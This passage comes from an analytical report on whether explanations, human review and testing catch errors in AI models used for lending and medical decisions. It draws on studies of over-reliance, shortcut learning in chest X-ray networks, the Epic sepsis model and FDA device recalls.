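| Challenged the reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the ignored information | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt confident about challenging decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked understood some aspects of it better and felt more confident, but were much worse at objecting when its logic was bad. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see the rule focus on whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule is good. They also suggest that errors are harder to spot among more information, which might explain why people given the long list of data were slightly worse at catching the data error.

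The result is awkward for defenders of interpretable models, because the algorithm was a small decision tree and disclosing its rule made people less likely to challenge it. But it doesn't show that experts reviewing a whole model would react the same way. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment also can't show that explaining a decision is worse than giving no explanation. The researchers decided which refusals were wrong using their own simplified predictions of who would miss a payment, so a cautious lender might also have refused the man with the debt collection account.

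Still, a regulator shouldn't judge a notice by asking consumers whether they find it helpful. More than 90% of participants in every group said the information was helpful, including the group that missed the most errors.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their advice in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which these explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

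Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made participants more accurate overall, but did so by making them follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right, as in the loan officer example.

Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more, even though the researchers had arranged the cases so that the AI was no more likely to be right when they agreed. When the two disagreed, people's decisions didn't change.

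An explanation that cites medical sources should be easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. First, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone. They then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and switched away from 23 right ones.

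The sources were informative. When most of the physicians rating a question thought at least one source supported the assistant's answer, that answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But sources that seemed to support a wrong answer were dangerous:

| | Physician saw no supporting source | Physician saw a supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
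| Physician right, assistant wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The bottom row is based on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers would appear well supported. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have read the sources more generously, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. The study therefore doesn't prove that the citations caused these mistakes, but it does show that physicians can inspect and judge the evidence and still be misled, because a real source can seem to support a wrong conclusion.

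### When explanations have helped

Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, people who also got an explanation were less likely to accept a wrong exit. Following a marked route and seeing whether it runs through a wall is much easier than solving a large maze. People also relied on wrong answers less when they earned more for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people over-rely on AI partly because they decide that checking isn't worth the effort.

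This fits the consumer experiment, in which participants caught the false debt collection account more than 90% of the time. They only had to compare one line of the explanation with one line of the applicant's profile. They could not have learned from a similar comparison that the algorithm should have considered income.

Evidence from actual lending is also encouraging. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendations. They didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often than the other evaluators did, but they were better at choosing when to disagree. The improvement came when the factors seemed to contradict one another. These evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. The article, an interview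 with Lu, gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Lu also found that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

Mishra and colleagues cite a similar result for language models, in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. This helps only if bad answers tend to come with inconsistent explanations. A biased model's explanations can be consistent, and a heat map contains no argument to check for contradictions.

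Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept the advice, for instance by having them decide first. Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. It isn't a complete solution, because the dermatology physicians also answered first and still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers when the assistant was wrong.

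An explanation can be quick to check and still not help people catch errors. A clinician needs only a few seconds to see that a heat map highlights bone instead of lung, yet the maps in Jabbour's study did little to help clinicians catch the model's errors. People probably also need to know what the explanation means and to suspect that the model could be wrong. Training might help with both, but the study didn't test it.

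### What human oversight is worth as a condition of approval

Regulators often accept an opaque model partly because a person will review its outputs. For example, the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose for banks would let closer human oversight help compensate for a missing explanation. The experiments suggest that regulators shouldn't treat a reviewer's presence alone as much of a safeguard, even if she gets an explanation.

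In the US, the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software discusses this problem as automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* notes that the agency moved this discussion to the condition that a doctor can independently review the basis for the software's advice. Cooley calls the FDA's position on urgent advice controversial because doctors make urgent decisions all the time. It also complains that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute.

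That evidence is weak, but the newer experiments support the FDA's general concern and suggest that lack of time isn't the only obstacle. The dermatology physicians had the sources and were instructed to judge them, which is close to the review the FDA has in mind, but wrong answers still misled some of them. The FDA asks developers for more than sources, and none of these experiments tested whether the extra information helps. That would be worth testing, because software that meets the condition can avoid the agency's review altogether.

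Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had also questioned using a "human in the loop" as a tool for governing AI. They suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more. The law firm Freshfields describes FSB practices that list six forms of human oversight, including human approval of every decision and arrangements in which people handle only the exceptions. Under these practices, a firm should choose among the forms according to the risk, how far the system acts on its own and how explainable it is.

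The number of outputs is one reason to agree with the officials. If a bank's language model writes 50,000 messages a day and each takes two minutes to check, the bank needs more than 200 people working eight-hour days to check them all. They would be looking for rare mistakes in fluent text, which is tedious work that people do badly. But while holding a senior manager accountable gives that manager a reason to invest in tests and monitoring, someone still has to find the customers who got wrong answers.

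A regulator can ask for evidence that human review works before counting it as a safeguard. The developer or bank could mix known errors into a reviewer's ordinary cases and record how many of the errors she catches and how many correct decisions she overturns. Airport security does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 independent planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%, and the regulator can decide whether that is enough for the intended use. If they catch only 20, the application for approval should have to succeed without relying on human review.

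## What testing misses, and whether explanations reveal it

If human reviewers miss many of a model's errors, people depend more on the tests it passed before use. The main objection to relying on those tests is that a model can pass them for the wrong reason. It may have learned a shortcut, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the developer's data but not reliably elsewhere. Test cases from the same source contain the same pattern, so the model scores well. The fault appears only after a distribution shift, when the model receives data unlike the developer's, for instance because another hospital starts using it.

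### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. On new patients from the same two institutions, its AUC was 0.931, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without pneumonia 93% of the time. On patients from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

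Even the 0.931 overstated how well the network could detect pneumonia within either hospital. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined score was higher because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the NIH. If we pair a random sick patient with a random healthy one from the combined test, then in almost three-quarters of the pairs the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore scores 0.861.

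A network can easily learn that rule. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two places. Technicians put a metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but most other parts of the picture also revealed the hospital.

To see whether pneumonia networks exploit this, the researchers built training sets that had the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the sick patients differently between the two hospitals:

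| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

A regulator who saw only the middle column would have preferred the network that did worst in Indiana. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could also reflect other differences in the Indiana patients, or chance, since only 39 of their X-rays showed pneumonia.

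Developers could make this mistake even more easily during the pandemic. Several well-known models for detecting COVID-19 were trained on X-rays of infected patients from journal articles and websites, and X-rays of uninfected patients from the NIH, so any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they lost about half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. In a later version of the work, included in DeGrave (2024), *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76. Networks trained on X-rays from a single region of Spain did no better; their AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70.

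Shortcuts also occur outside X-rays. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* describes an analysis of more than 8,000 cancer samples. It gives the example of a model that should detect mutations in a gene called BRAF but learns to look for another feature that often accompanies them. Such a model fails on patients who have one without the other.

### Models with the same score

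A test score may also fail to distinguish models that will later behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs the copies were about 76% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two copies that tied on the ordinary test would typically differ by almost three points on the pixelated one.

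Pixelated photographs are an artificial example, but D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem when models that look for eye disease were tested on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. The variety of equally good models that Rudin welcomes is therefore a reason for caution too. An approved model retrained with the same data and method may get the same score but behave differently on a new camera, so the developer should repeat both the original test and the tests under new conditions.

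### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure in hospitals involves sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes so that staff can start treatment early. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They studied 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It would have raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%, and 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients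 to find one with sepsis. Of those 843 patients, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics, which is one for every 38 patients with an alert.

#### Why the figures differed

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an order helps a model predict what the doctor will record but does little to warn the doctor.

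Later studies support this account. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in two county emergency departments, the model detected 14.7% of cases within six hours, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

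Epic disputed the Michigan findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and hadn't tuned the model first, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The choice of threshold affects the number of alerts but can't explain the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Tuning might have helped. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under the company's definition of sepsis, but a hospital that wants early warnings needs a definition that doesn't depend on when doctors act.

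#### Whether testing failed or was missing

Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. But the FDA did not have to review it before hospitals used it, and no formal system monitored its safety across hospitals, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The Michigan researchers said nobody had published an independent validation. Epic told Pew that the researchers had overlooked two published studies.

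Epic's sepsis model lacked most of the outside testing that people who favor approval based on results ask for. Epic's own testing also had a flaw that more data wouldn't have fixed, because testing another million patients using the same definition of sepsis would probably have given a similar score. Pew describes a comparable mistake in a tool that hospitals used to allocate extra care. The tool predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their health, and underestimated the needs of Black patients because less money was spent on their care. A test that only compared predicted costs with actual costs could not have revealed the problem.

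The first version of the model was a logistic regression, which people can read if they have its inputs and weights. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. If so, being able to inspect the model did not keep hundreds of hospitals from adopting it.

#### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to follow. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own patients. It beat the old version at every site, with an AUC ranging from 0.82 to 0.92.

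The best threshold still depended on the hospital. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. With those thresholds, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The study didn't test whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

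Even the AUC depends on what the tester counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the new version scored 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction. A nurse has to decide what to do about each alert when it arrives, so the second figure may be closer to her experience.

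Regulators have partly caught up. MedTech Dive reports that 2022 FDA guidance treats software that scores a patient's risk of a condition as a medical device, and that the agency later authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, from Prenosis. The FDA cleared another, from Bayesian Health, on 30 April (FDA, 2026).

### The evidence behind authorised devices

FDA authorisation often rests on less evidence than the public might expect. Most AI devices go through the lighter 510(k) route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. Some devices, such as the eye-screening system IDx-DR, don't need to be tested on patient outcomes, but many lack even a reported test of their performance in clinical use.

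Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Even when a device has a reported study, much of the information about that study may be missing. Windecker and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that, of the 13 recalled devices with a study, only four had details of the study's design and only one had results by sex.

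The difference in recall rates doesn't prove that clinical studies prevent recalls, because makers who run studies may also be more careful in other ways. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with no information about a study had a 39% higher recall rate than devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link. Among the 950 devices in its sample, those without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Of the 182 recalls counted, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

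Recalls are also a poor measure of shortcuts. In Ren and colleagues' data, 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, so some recalls probably had nothing to do with AI. A company can also fix a model with a software update that nobody labels a recall.

Incident reports also miss many problems. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's incident database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. A shortcut is especially unlikely to produce a report, because a doctor who sees one missed pneumonia can't tell from it that the model misses too many.

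### When explanations found the fault

DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to find out what their COVID-19 networks had learned. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left-right markers and the patient's shoulders, and also the edges of the picture. The researchers then trained other networks to redraw X-rays of infected patients as uninfected ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs but often changed the markers too.

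They confirmed the suspicion by swapping the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, which raised the network's estimate for the uninfected patient from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect. A hospital that had only run the outside test would have known that the network was unreliable, but not that markers were part of the reason.

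Knowing about the markers didn't make the problem easy to fix. DeGrave reports that cropping the markers out of the images brought no improvement, probably because the network could use other differences instead. Training on infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals and period worked better, raising the AUC on outside data from 0.70 to 0.80 with about one-twentieth as many images.

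Several of the original developers had also looked at saliency maps. They published one to three maps each and reported no shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues looked at many more, and they were already suspicious because of how the data had been assembled and the poor results at other hospitals.

Explanations do much worse without such a clue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added artificial signals to training pictures to produce models known to rely on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal the problem to someone who didn't know what the signal was. They tried three kinds: feature attributions, scores for how much a nameable concept affects the output, and lists of the training examples that most influenced the output. All three were ineffective, especially for signals that are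 hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also raised false alarms about models that didn't use the signal.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective even when the signal is unknown, and proposes a way to measure how much they reveal about it. The measure would help in choosing among explanation methods. But the information in an explanation is useful only if somebody can recognise it, and a regulator usually has one finished model and no version known to be sound to compare it with.

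DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. Their results support asking developers to examine many cases and test any suspicion by changing the input. They don't show that giving doctors a heat map with each X-ray would have the same benefit, and the published maps that revealed nothing suggest it often wouldn't.

### Better tests, and how often hospitals run them

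Defenders of validation can reply that better tests would have caught most of these faults without any explanation of the models. A test in Indiana revealed the fault in the pneumonia network, and a fairer definition of sepsis revealed the fault in Epic's model. These faults were common enough for outside tests to find, although aviation authorities found that such tests can't establish that very rare failures are rare enough.

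Some shortcuts survive an outside test. In both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and networks could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at either set of hospitals. Zech and colleagues mention an even more widespread shortcut, in which a network might learn to recognize a collapsed lung by the chest tube doctors insert to treat it. That network could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need it most.

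Stress tests can find such faults by changing or isolating the suspected shortcut. For the chest tube, a tester can measure accuracy on only the patients without one. DeGrave describes a skin cancer system, approved in Europe, that relied partly on the purple ink surgeons use to mark skin. Researchers discovered this by comparing the system's outputs before and after they applied the ink. Developers can also test a dataset for shortcuts before training a system on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to detect one shortcut each, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate infected from uninfected patients, the dataset contains that shortcut. One popular COVID-19 dataset had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither.

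Like the explanations in Adebayo and colleagues' study, these tests work best when someone has guessed what to look for. Explanations can suggest some of the problems to test for, so developers have good reason to use both explanations and tests.

A silent trial involves less guesswork. The hospital runs the model on current patients, hides its outputs from staff and compares them with what happens later. This tests the model on the hospital's own equipment and records before it can affect anyone's care. Silent trials aren't always practical once a hospital depends on a model. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts, so only the old version could run in the background after the switch.

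Many hospitals skip even simpler checks. In a national survey published in *Health Affairs* in 2025 and cited by Wong and colleagues, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. It is less clear how many run silent trials. Developers' data can also be geographically narrow. Pew cites a 2020 analysis of 74 studies used to develop AI for medical images. Most of the studies relied on patients from California, New York or Massachusetts, and 34 states contributed no patients.

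#### Monitoring after approval

Even a locked model that passed every test can perform worse when the conditions it is used in change. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses said they were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as a possible cause, since the new patients differed from earlier ones. It adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff. Nurses would have had more trouble noticing the problem if the model had issued too few alerts.

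Accuracy is harder to monitor than the number of alerts, partly because a model can change the outcomes used to judge it. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a doubtful case may count as sepsis and make the model look more accurate. An alert that leads to early treatment and so prevents sepsis may look like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues checked for the first problem by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch, and found no significant difference.

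A hospital can make the comparison fairer by first introducing alerts on a few randomly chosen wards while the model runs silently on the others. It can then compare the two groups on deaths and treatment times, which don't depend on the model's definition of sepsis. The hospital has to plan this comparison before it turns on the alerts everywhere.
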